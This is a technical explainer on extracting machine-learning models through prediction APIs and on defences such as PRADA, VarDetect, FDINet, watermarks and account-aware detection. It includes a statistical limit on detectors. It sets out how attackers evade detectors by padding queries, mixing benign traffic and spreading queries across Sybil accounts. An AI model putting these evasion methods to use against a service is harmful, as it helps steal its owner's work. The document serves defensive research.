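# Detecting and deterring model extraction: anomaly detection, watermarks and legal penalties

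## What is model extraction, and where can a defender step in?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model through its public interface. A company trains a model, keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own servers, and lets customers send inputs and receive predictions, often for a fee per query. An attacker signs up as a customer, gathers enough predictions, and trains another model to produce the same ones. The model under attack is called the *victim model*, and the copy is called the *surrogate*. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists "knockoff", "copycat", "clone" and "student" among the other names for a surrogate.

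The motive is usually money, because training data, expert labelling and computing time are expensive and the victim's predictions are cheap. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this attacker a thief. They also describe a reconnaissance attacker, who wants a private copy to study, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original.

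### The attack, step by step

The attacker first chooses queries. These may come from the victim's own domain (bird photographs for a bird classifier), from a large public collection unrelated to the task, or from a program that synthesises inputs. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, describes synthetic queries that maximise the disagreement between victim and surrogate, so that each answer is useful for training the surrogate. The number of queries the attacker sends is the *query budget*.

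Next the attacker sends the queries and stores the answers. How much an answer reveals depends on the interface. Some classifiers return only the most likely label, some return the top few labels with scores, and some return a probability for every class. Researchers call the stored pairs of queries and answers the transfer set.

In the third step, the attacker trains the surrogate to minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the surrogate's. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels come from the victim instead of human annotators.

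Finally, the attacker sells access to the surrogate, builds it into a product, or runs it in private. If the surrogate stays private, nobody else can inspect it, including the owner of the victim model.

Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Engineers routinely distil a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student" that costs less to run. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher belongs to someone else who has not allowed it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which is one reason the defences discussed below rely so heavily on circumstantial evidence.

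### What counts as a copy

A few papers on the subject date from as early as 2005, but the bulk of the research follows Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest attack needs only school algebra. A logistic regression, one of the most basic classifiers, computes a confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$ from an input $x$ with $d$ features. Rearranged, this is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$, so every answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers $w$ and $\beta$. About $d+1$ queries settle the matter. On Amazon's service 650 queries and 70 seconds sufficed to copy a digit classifier; on BigML's, a decision tree took 4,013 queries and a different, search-based method. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested. (The researchers had trained the victims themselves, in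 their own accounts.)

Solving for the exact parameters works for very small models. For anything larger the word "copy" needs more care, and Jagielski and colleagues separate several goals that it tends to blur:

- *Task accuracy*: the surrogate gives the correct answer as often as possible on the victim's task. Whether it makes the same mistakes as the victim is irrelevant.
- *Fidelity*: the surrogate gives the victim's answer, right or wrong, as often as possible on inputs from some stated distribution.
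- *Functional equivalence*: the surrogate agrees with the victim on every possible input.
- *Exact extraction*: the surrogate has the same architecture and the same weights.

An attacker cannot achieve exact extraction of the usual kinds of network through queries alone. If one doubles all the weights leading into a neuron and halves all the weights leading out of it, a network with the common ReLU activation still computes exactly the same function, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by their answers. Jagielski and colleagues achieved functional equivalence by locating the points at which individual neurons switch on and working back from them to the weights, but only for single-hidden-layer networks whose outputs the attacker could read to 64-bit precision. Stealing weights by taking the files from a server involves no queries.

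A surrogate can score high on either accuracy or fidelity without scoring high on the other. In one reference experiment from *Knockoff Nets*, a paper introduced below, a surrogate trained on the victim's answers scored 82.6% on a test where the victim scored 78.8%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 3.8% of the test images. Jagielski and colleagues measured the limits of agreement on small pictures of clothing, giving the attacker the victim's exact training images. Agreement reached 93.4% on ordinary test pictures but fell to about 60% on images of random pixels. Reusing the victim's random seeds hardly raised it. A learned surrogate therefore agrees with its victim more on inputs that resemble the training data than on other inputs.

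### Copying with unrelated pictures

The 2016 approach did not carry over to modern image classifiers. *Knockoff Nets*, in the version published in 2019, reports that the approach did no better than chance. The paper's own attack, first described in 2018 (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz), imitates the victim model without trying to recover its parameters. It assumes the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, its training data or what the output classes mean. The attacker sends the victim random photographs from a large public collection, then trains a network already pretrained on general visual tasks to reproduce the returned probabilities.

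The attack mostly worked even when the photographs had nothing to do with the task. With 60,000 queries, surrogates reached 81% to 96% of the victim's accuracy on four tasks. One victim recognised 200 bird species, more than 90% of which never appeared in the attacker's pictures. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, this time using photographs of faces, and reached roughly 80% of its accuracy for $30 of queries.

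In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on three of the original tasks and two new ones. They used 100,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

| Victim's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
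| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease, from retina images | none | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| 43 traffic signs | none | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | none, by label | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The surrogate models reached 75% to 97% of their victims' accuracy. Overlap between the attacker's ImageNet pictures and the victim's classes explains little of this variation. The surrogates for traffic signs and retina images fell at opposite ends of the range, though neither task shares a class with ImageNet.

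These results somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because victim and surrogate both started from the same pretrained network. When Atli and colleagues trained two victims from scratch on other architectures, the surrogates reached only 0.59 to 0.76 of their accuracy. The attack also needs varied images. Surrogates trained by querying the other four victims with retina images scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. A much stronger victim is also harder to match. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier that had learned from a billion Instagram images and scored 84.2%. With about 130,000 queries, they trained a surrogate that scored 64.5%, two points higher than the same network trained on free public labels.

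Data from the victim's own domain probably helps an attacker most. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker all 50,000 training images of a classifier of animals and vehicles, without their labels, and let it query only a few. Using a method that also learns from unlabelled images, the attacker's copy reached 88.0% accuracy after 250 queries, against 95.75% for the victim. Atli and colleagues needed to query 100,000 unrelated images to reach about the same accuracy on the same task. The 400-fold difference in queries is only indicative, because the victims differed and few real attackers will have the victim's training images. Still, a defender cannot count on extraction requiring a conspicuous number of queries.

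The models people worry about losing are no longer bird classifiers, but *Knockoff Nets* and the 2016 work by Tramèr and colleagues still provide standard test attacks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and a descendant of the 2016 attack in its experiments. The definition of extraction has also lasted. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) describe it as replicating proprietary models "via limited model queries", which fits the 2016 work too.

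Distilling a language model follows the same procedure, with text instead of pictures. The attacker sends prompts to the victim and trains the surrogate to predict each reply word by word. The 2026 campaigns against Anthropic's Claude models worked this way. A text interface often returns no probabilities, but a reply of several hundred words, with its reasoning and style, carries far more information than one label out of 200. The goal is nearly always task accuracy, since an attacker who wants a good coding assistant has no need to reproduce the victim's errors.

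### In-distribution, but relative to what?

Much of the work on detection assumes that an attacker's queries look unusual. *In-distribution* data come from the same statistical distribution as some reference collection, and *out-of-distribution* data come from a different one. Both terms therefore depend on the choice of reference, and a defender has two to choose from.

The victim's training data can differ from its *benign traffic*, the queries that legitimate users send. Atli and colleagues treat the two as the same in their experiments, where honest customers send pictures from the same source as the training set. But suppose a bird classifier learned from 6,000 sharp, well-framed photographs. Its real users will also send blurry pictures of distant birds, birds behind glass, screenshots, and occasionally a cat. Much of this honest traffic is out-of-distribution relative to the training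 data. An attacker who downloads a public set of good bird photographs, however, sends in-distribution queries that, if anything, resemble the training data more closely than the customers' queries do.

A detector that measures distance from the training data can flag customers while missing attackers. Measuring distance from benign traffic avoids some of these errors, but it requires a record of real traffic that is reasonably free of attacks, which a new service doesn't have. Detection is even harder for a general-purpose language model, because benign traffic includes almost anything people write.

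Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The *true positive rate* is the share of attack traffic that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of benign traffic that it flags by mistake. Some papers instead give the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Suppose the bird service receives 10,000 queries in a day, of which 100 come from an attacker. The detector flags 90 of the attacker's queries and 495 of the other 9,900, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. It has raised 585 alarms, and 85% of them are for honest customers' queries. The rarity of attacks strongly affects how useful an alarm is, but neither rate depends on it. A detector that cannot tell attack traffic from benign traffic flags both at the same rate, so a high true positive rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

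### Three places to act

The owner of a victim model can intervene on the incoming queries, on the outgoing answers, or on a suspect model after the fact.

A monitor can check each query in isolation, as the filter of Atli and colleagues does, or search an account's whole history for patterns that no single query shows. The owner can then refuse the queries, slow the account down or close it. Attackers can counter monitoring by history with *Sybil accounts*, many accounts run by one party so that none looks suspicious. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that detection cannot protect a model on its own. The owner learns that someone is stealing the model, or already has, and by then the attacker has the answers.

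The owner can make the answers less useful for training a surrogate by rounding the probabilities, returning only the top label, or adding small distortions. The evidence that this works is mixed. Orekondy and colleagues found that rounding to two decimal places left the surrogate with 0.99 of its original accuracy, and returning only the top label left it with 0.76 to 0.84. Atli and colleagues found that the number of classes matters. With labels alone, the surrogate of the bird classifier fell from 0.71 to 0.23 of the victim's accuracy, while the traffic-sign surrogate fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. These changes also deprive honest customers of the same information. They are barely an option for a language model, since customers pay for the full answer.

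The answers can also carry a *watermark*, a secret pattern that the owner places in a model or its outputs to test for later. In a classifier, this is typically a *trigger set*, a collection of secret inputs to which the watermarked model gives odd labels that no independent model would. In generated text, it is a statistical bias in the choice of words. The trace that such text leaves in a language model trained on it is called *radioactivity*.

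Once a suspect model turns up, the owner can query it and look for the watermark, or for a *fingerprint*, a trait the victim model had without the owner adding it. A match may support a complaint under the terms of service or a lawsuit. These checks do not stop the copying. Atli and colleagues doubted that anything would stop a capable attacker, but they recommended studying such checks further as a deterrent, because thieves have less to gain from a surrogate they cannot safely exploit at scale. The owner needs access to the suspect model, and the watermark or fingerprint must have survived the copying. Watermarks that rely on trigger sets may not survive, because the triggers tend to be strange inputs, on which a learned surrogate agrees least with its victim.

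## How do detectors recognise extraction queries sent to a classifier?

To catch an extraction in progress, an owner can use only the incoming queries. Researchers have built several monitors for image classifiers, each based on a guess about how an attacker's pictures differ from a customer's. The attacker's pictures may be too evenly spaced, show the wrong subject, or together form an unusual mixture. A detector works only against attackers who fit its guess, so its success rates mean little without details of the attackers and customers used to test it.

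### The spacing of one client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed what they believed to be the first general-purpose detector of extraction attacks on neural networks in *PRADA*. They focused on attackers who have few real pictures. Such an attacker sends a small seed set, trains a rough surrogate on the answers, and makes further queries by altering the pictures already sent. In a well-known version by Papernot and colleagues (2017), the attacker shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the current answer less likely.

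Altering pictures this way leaves a trace in the distances between them. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the old and new pictures is $\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = 2.8$, whatever digit they show. The actual distance is somewhat shorter because pixels that are already black cannot get darker. Real pictures are not separated by any such fixed distance.

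PRADA checks each client for this as follows:

1. The victim classifies the new query, say as a 7.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the query to the client's earlier queries that the victim also classified as 7, and stores the smallest one. To save memory, it compares the query only with a retained subset of the earlier ones.
3. The query joins that subset if its smallest distance is above a cut-off, set at the mean of the subset's own smallest distances minus one standard deviation. Near-duplicates therefore stay out.
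4. Once the client has more than 100 stored distances, pooled over all classes, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic $W$ on the rest.
5. If $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$, PRADA raises an alarm.

The statistic measures how closely a list of numbers follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, s_{(i)}\Big)^2 \Big/ \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

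Here $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots$ are the stored distances in ascending order, $\bar{s}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are calculated from the values expected in a sorted normal sample of the same size. $W$ is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for anything else.

Suppose a customer sends real digits, and the stored distances are 5.1, 6.0, 6.6, 7.1, 7.5, 7.9, 8.3, 8.8, 9.4 and 10.3. They bunch in the middle and thin out evenly on both sides, and $W$ is 0.996. An attacker's four seed pictures give 6.0, 7.1, 8.3 and 9.4, and then six altered pictures give 2.8 each. Now $W$ is 0.74. With $\delta$ at 0.96, a value that Juuti and colleagues used for digits, the attacker triggers the alarm and the customer doesn't. (These distances are invented, and the real PRADA would wait for more than 100 of them.)

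PRADA assumes that honest queries produce distances that are roughly normally distributed. This assumption needs testing, because PRADA uses smallest distances between real pictures, while the similar result mathematicians have shown is for pairs of random points in a box. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 customers of a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. Each sent 6,000 pictures, which came from the victim's own collection, from a different collection of digits or signs, or from random pixels. Other simulated customers sent runs of 30 pictures of one road sign, as a car would while driving up to it. A block of 50 queries with at least one alarm counted as a false positive. The table shows how many queries into each attack the alarm went off.

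| Victim and threshold | False positives | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the cars | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The seed set for digits had 100 pictures, so two of the attackers got only 20 or 30 altered pictures through before the alarm. Juuti and colleagues claim to detect all prior attacks with no false positives. This is true as worded, but "prior" covers only the two attacks by Tramèr, Papernot and their colleagues. Juuti and colleagues devised T-RND and COLOR themselves, and T-RND escaped detection on traffic signs at the only threshold that gave no false positives there. It alters pictures in large steps, and the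 resulting distances resemble those between real signs. A threshold of 0.94 caught it but also set off many alarms over the cars.

PRADA ignores what the pictures show. Customers who send random pixels pass as benign, and so do the first 5,000 queries of the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which are also random pixels. Unrelated photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, mostly pass for the same reason. In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) re-ran PRADA on batches of 500 queries to four victim models. It flagged 97% to 100% of the batches from two attacks that alter seed pictures, but only 0% to 28% of those from Knockoff Nets. On three of the four models, it flagged honest customers more often than it flagged Knockoff Nets attackers.

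Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who pads the attack with useless queries to restore the bell shape. They estimated that this would take three to ten extra queries for every useful one, and several methods they tried for producing suitable pictures failed. They concede that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA. The method should also work on other kinds of data if the owner has a sensible way to measure distance between inputs, which is harder to find for text.

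### One query at a time

Atli and colleagues built a filter for the attack that PRADA misses. It checks the subject of each picture and keeps no record of earlier queries. They took a 101-layer network already trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and replaced the final layer with a logistic regression. They then trained the regression to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Larger frozen networks did better, up to a point. For a bird classifier, an 18-layer version of the filter caught 84% of attack pictures and passed 84% of legitimate ones, while both rates were 93% for the 101-layer version.

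In the tests, customers sent the victim's test images and attackers sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs. Atli and colleagues compared the filter with three existing scores for detecting out-of-distribution pictures. Baseline, the simplest, and ODIN, a refinement of it, both use the victim's output probabilities, on the theory that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's internal features lie from the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training data. The last three columns give the share of attackers' pictures that each score flagged when it passed the same share of customers' pictures as the filter.

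| Victim's task | Filter: attack pictures flagged | Filter: honest pictures passed | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 48% | 54% | 19% |
| Retina images | 99% | 99% | 1% | 25% | 98% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 42% | 56% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 96% | 96% | 28% | 54% | 89% |

A classifier's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether a query is an extraction attempt. The retina classifier has to assign even holiday photos to one of five grades of eye disease, and Baseline, which relies on confidence, flagged hardly any of them. The Mahalanobis score did almost as well as the filter on retina images but did badly on birds.

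The comparison favours the filter because it was trained on photographs like the attacker's, while the other scores needed none. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, call this access to attack data unrealistic. Atli and colleagues partly address the problem by repeating the test with 20,000 pictures from OpenImages, which the filter had not been trained on. All four pairs of rates stayed the same. But OpenImages is a general-purpose collection like ImageNet, so this result covers only attackers who send general photographs. The filter failed on a fifth victim, which was trained on everyday objects similar to those in ImageNet, and Atli and colleagues expect any such detector to fail once the attacker's pictures match the victim's training data.

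The filter is also strict enough to reject legitimate queries. One in 14 bird pictures failed the check, even though they came from the victim's own collection.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAME*, score single queries without any examples of attack pictures. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on the victim's training images with parts of each image hidden. Pictures unlike those images come back badly distorted. Altered seed pictures come back almost intact, however, because they still look like training images. To catch these, Xie and colleagues train a second classifier to give the victim's answers on rebuilt pictures. An attacker's alterations push the victim towards a different answer, and the second classifier tends not to follow. The score of a query $x$ combines both signals:

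$$S(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert F_V(x) - F_{aux}(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt picture, $F_V$ the victim, $F_{aux}$ the second classifier and $\alpha$ a weight that the owner chooses. The owner needs no query history or access to the victim's internals, but must assume that the autoencoder can rebuild the pictures honest customers send. Xie and colleagues tested the method on victims trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against Knockoff Nets, altered seed pictures and fully synthetic queries, and report that it detected attacks better than rival methods. In the digit test, the attacker also sent handwritten digits, but from a different collection, and reconstruction error separated them from the customers' digits better than confidence did.

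### What an account sends over time

Honest customers occasionally send unusual images, and Pal and colleagues argue that raising an alarm for each one would overwhelm a security team without stopping any theft. Their monitor, VarDetect, instead keeps an account's latest 100 queries and compares them as a set with the victim's training images.

It too relies on an autoencoder, which turns each picture into a code of 32 numbers. Training gathers the codes of the victim's images around one point and the codes of noisy copies of those images around another. The noisy copies stand in for attack pictures, so the owner needs no real ones. VarDetect then computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the account's codes $A$ and the training codes $B$. Its square is

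$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B) = \overline{K(a,a')} + \overline{K(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{K(a,b)}$$

where $K$ is large for two codes that lie close together and the bars are averages over pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is near zero. If the account's codes lie elsewhere, the last average shrinks and the discrepancy grows.

Pal and colleagues counted a wider range of queries as legitimate than Atli and colleagues did. Some of their customers sent the victim classifier's test images, while others sent images from classes missing from its training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. Attackers sent random noise, altered real pictures or ImageNet photographs. With the threshold at 0.5, their detector, VarDetect, flagged all three kinds of attacker and neither kind of customer on classifiers of clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. At 0.25,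 it also flagged customers who sent unfamiliar clothes or signs. At 1.0, it missed attackers who sent ImageNet photographs to two of the three classifiers.

They then blocked accounts automatically at the stricter threshold of 0.25 and measured the surrogates that each attacker could still train with a budget of 100,000 queries.

| Victim's task | Unrelated photographs: undefended | Unrelated photographs: defended | Altered real pictures: undefended | Altered real pictures: defended |
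|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 81.1% | 12.2% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Traffic signs | 94.0% | 6.7% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| House numbers | 92.6% | 15.7% | 71.1% | 41.4% |

Blocking ruined the attack that used unrelated photographs. It did much less against the attack that used altered real pictures, most likely because that attacker starts with genuine examples from the victim's domain and has the answers to them before any alarm. Even a quick alarm can therefore leave the attacker with a usable surrogate.

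An attacker can also mix malicious queries with ordinary ones. At the 0.25 threshold, VarDetect caught every tested mixture in which 15% of the queries were malicious, except for unrelated photographs sent to the traffic-sign classifier, which it caught at 25%. On clothing, it missed mixtures with 5% malicious queries. The VarDetect paper estimates that evading detection makes the attack 4 to 6.7 times as long, and the attacker must also find ordinary images to mix in.

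*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses a similarity encoder, a network trained to place similar pictures close together even after small deliberate alterations. This suits attacks that repeatedly alter the same seed pictures. It also assumes that honest customers don't send long runs of near-identical pictures, but the cars in the PRADA tests did. In the re-run by Yao and colleagues, with 500 queries per batch, SEAT flagged 69% to 91% of batches of altered pictures and 75% to 90% of batches of synthetic ones, with false positive rates of 0% to 4%. Its detection rate against Knockoff Nets ranged from 65% on traffic signs to 0% on faces. These figures come from the designers of a competing detector, who trained their own version of the encoder.

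FDINet, a detector by Yao and colleagues, compares each query with training images called anchors. For each class, the anchors are the 20 or 100 images that the victim model classifies with the highest confidence. When a query arrives, FDINet measures the distance between its features and those of each anchor for the predicted class, at five depths in the victim model, so 100 anchors give 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to label the query benign or suspicious, and FDINet raises an alarm if the share of suspicious queries in a batch exceeds a threshold.

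The victim models in the tests classified CIFAR-10 pictures, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions, and their customers' queries resembled the training images. With only 50 queries per batch, FDINet flagged between 80% and 100% of the batches from six attacks, at false positive rates of at most 4.1%. At the same batch size, SEAT never flagged more than 43%, and PRADA flagged none because it computes nothing until it has more than 100 distances.

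However, FDINet's small classifier needs examples of suspicious pictures, and for three of the four victims these came from the same collection as the Knockoff attacker's queries, though the individual pictures differed. A real owner wouldn't know which collection to train on. The collections differed only for faces, where FDINet still flagged 84% of the Knockoff batches, which is probably the most informative result in the paper. When the Knockoff attacker on CIFAR-10 had a few of the victim's training images to imitate, detection fell from 80% to between 32% and 51%, a decrease that Yao and colleagues call slight.

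Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, manage without a trained detector or any attack pictures. They summarise the victim's internal features for each class $c$ by a mean $\mu_c^r$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c^r$, which records how the features spread and vary together. They do the same for each account's recent queries, usually the last 64, sorted by predicted class, which gives $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$. The difference for one class is the squared Fréchet distance between the two bell-shaped clouds:

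$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\right]$$

The first term grows when the account's pictures are, on average, far from the centre of their class, and the second grows when their variation differs from what is normal for that class. An account's score is the average of $d_c$ over the classes, weighted by how many of its recent queries fell in each. The weighting protects a customer who is interested in only three of the ten digits, whose queries would look abnormal if compared with the whole training set.

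Mei and colleagues assume that benign queries are, overall, closer in meaning to the training data than malicious ones, and that the victim model's features reflect the difference. Their paper counts benign accounts as the positives, so its "false positive rate" is the share of malicious queries that pass. They fixed the false alarm rate at 5% and measured that share. When they simulated benign customers with the victim's test images, no malicious queries passed on four of the five victims, and 11% passed on the fifth, which sorted pictures into 100 classes. When they used pictures from a different source instead, 8% to 14% passed for digits and 1% to 2% for CIFAR-10.

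This scheme returns random labels to flagged accounts. With the defence in place, the accuracy of a Knockoff surrogate of the CIFAR-10 victim fell from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the level of guessing, while the victim's own accuracy did not change. When Mei and colleagues let the attacker mix 5,000 genuine in-distribution pictures into the surrogate data, the resulting surrogate reached 25.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for one trained on the answers to the genuine pictures alone. They count this as a success because the extra queries no longer help the attacker, but it is a limited success for the owner, since the attacker does better by using only the genuine pictures.

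### Many accounts or one long record

SAME and the filter of Atli and colleagues both assess each picture separately, whichever account sends it, so Sybil accounts don't help an attacker evade them. But this means they can't use an account's earlier queries as evidence, even when assessing its 50,000th picture.

Keeping a record of each account's queries lets a detector combine weak evidence. Suppose a crude detector flags 60% of an attacker's pictures and 20% of a customer's. It would be useless for filtering individual queries, but over a batch of 50, the attacker would collect about 30 flags and the customer about 10. If the errors are independent, an alarm set at more than 20 flags would be wrong for fewer than 1% of batches from either one. This is why FDINet and the account-aware detector can tolerate an occasional strange picture.

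An account's query record is useful only once it reaches a certain length, and an attacker with many accounts can keep each record short. VarDetect computes no score until an account has sent 100 queries, so an attacker who spreads 100,000 queries evenly across 2,000 accounts sends only 50 from each and is never scored. Mei and colleagues fill a new account's window with training images to prevent false alarms on a customer's first day, but this also makes an attacker's new account look normal at first. They leave Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one attacker) to future work.

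Yao and colleagues try to link colluding accounts. Queries from the same attack have similar FDINet distances, so the researchers use a standard statistical test to check whether two accounts' mean distances differ. If the test finds no significant difference, they treat the accounts as colluding. They report an accuracy above 91% in a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of which worked together.

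This may not work on a real service. Every simulated client sent 50,000 queries, but attackers use Sybil accounts so that each one sends only a few. With little data, a test for differences usually finds none, and this procedure would count that lack of evidence as collusion and link honest customers. The test also had trouble distinguishing Knockoff attackers from users of another attack, ActiveThief, because both drew their pictures from the same collection. Two unrelated customers who downloaded the same public dataset could presumably be linked in the same way.

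## Can any detector catch an attacker who queries with in-distribution public data?

The detectors described so far rely on oddities in the attacker's pictures, such as unnatural spacing or unrelated subjects. An attacker who copies a bird classifier by sending it public bird photographs may show no such oddities. Detection then depends on how closely the queries match those of honest customers and how many queries the owner can trace to the same person.

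### Public data from the victim's domain

Atli and colleagues regard an attacker with in-distribution data as the realistic case. Anyone who wants to copy a commercial model probably knows what it does, and research datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled examples from almost any field. If the attacker's pictures come from roughly the same distribution as the victim's training data, Atli and colleagues expect their filter to perform no better than chance, passing only 50% of honest pictures. They expect the same of other out-of-distribution detectors. They conclude that a service selling large numbers of cheap predictions cannot prevent extraction by such an attacker.

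They did not test this argument on fully matched data. Their closest experiment used the classifier of everyday objects on which their filter failed. Its training collection, Caltech-256, shares 42% of its categories with ImageNet, the source of the attacker's pictures. The filter flagged 63% of attack pictures and passed only 56% of honest customers' pictures, whereas both rates were at least 93% on the other four victim models. When the attacker used OpenImages instead, the rates were 61% and 59%.

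The three existing out-of-distribution scores also did badly at any false-alarm rate a business could tolerate. With thresholds that passed 95% of honest pictures, Baseline caught 13% of attack pictures, ODIN caught 11%, and the Mahalanobis score caught 5%, the same share that flagging 5% of all pictures at random would catch.

However, when Atli and colleagues changed the thresholds so that only 56% of honest pictures passed, Baseline and ODIN caught 87% and 88% of attack pictures, far more than the filter did, so the attack pictures still differed from the honest ones.

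### A limit on every detector

Suppose the owner records everything an account does, including its queries, their order and their timing. Call this record a stream $s$. Let $B(s)$ be the probability that an honest account produces $s$, and $A(s)$ the probability that an attacker's account does. However complicated a detector is, it amounts to a list $R$ of streams that trigger the alarm. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the sum of $A(s)$ over that list, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the sum of $B(s)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

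$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{s \in R} [A(s) - B(s)] \;\le \sum_{s:\, A(s) > B(s)} [A(s) - B(s)] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |A(s) - B(s)|$$

The inequality holds because the best list contains exactly the streams that attackers produce more often than customers do. Adding another stream cannot increase the difference, and removing one reduces it. The last step works because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total amount by which $A$ exceeds $B$ on some streams equals the total amount by which it falls short on others. Each total is therefore half the sum of absolute differences.

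The quantity on the right is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no stream could come from both. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply the same bound, which follows from Le Cam's lemma, to telling AI-written text from human text. The derivation works for any two sources. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that perfect detection would require every text that one source can produce to be impossible for the other. For extraction, this means that an attacker could never send a stream of queries that a customer might send.

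If attackers' query streams have the same distribution as customers', a detector's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate. An owner who accepts false alarms on 5% of honest accounts will catch at most 5% of attackers. Neither a better algorithm nor waiting for more queries helps, because the longer streams also have the same distribution.

### How small differences add up

With enough queries, the owner can use even a slight difference between the streams to detect the attacker. Suppose that 10% of honest queries to a bird service show a bird in flight, compared with 12% of the attacker's, because the public collection contains more such pictures. Assume that the queries are independent and that the owner accepts a false positive rate of 5%.

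With one query per account, the total variation distance for this feature is only 0.02. The best the owner can do is flag a random half of all pictures of flying birds, which catches 6% of attackers.

With 100 queries per account, the owner can count the flying birds. Honest accounts average 10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. If the counts follow a bell curve, 5% of honest accounts exceed $10 + 1.645 \times 3 \approx 14.9$. Attackers average 12, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and some 18% of them exceed the same threshold. (An exact calculation with whole numbers gives about 16%.)

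With 10,000 queries, honest accounts average 1,000 flying birds and the threshold is about 1,049. Attackers average 1,200, so the alarm catches practically all of them.

The table gives the share of attackers caught at a false positive rate of 5%, for three frequencies of the feature in attack traffic.

| Queries per account | 12% of attack queries | 11% of attack queries | 10%, the same as benign traffic |
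|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 29% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries the owner needs. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar relationship for independent samples in general, with the number needed on the order of $\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$. Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance for a single sample, and $\epsilon$ is the required quality of detection, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). They conclude that detection is always possible with enough samples unless the two distributions are identical. Schnell argues more cautiously that extra evidence cannot make the best detector worse, but reduces its error towards zero only if the sources continue to differ as more arrives.

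An attacker can exploit this dependence on volume by dividing the 10,000 queries among 100 Sybil accounts. If the owner cannot link the accounts, each one faces only the 100-query test, and the alarm catches about 18 of them. By then, those 18 have already received their 100 answers, so the attacker may lose only the accounts. If the service also has 10,000 honest accounts that have each sent 100 queries, the same test will flag about 500 of them. That number will typically vary by about 22 through chance, so the owner probably wouldn't notice 18 extra alarms.

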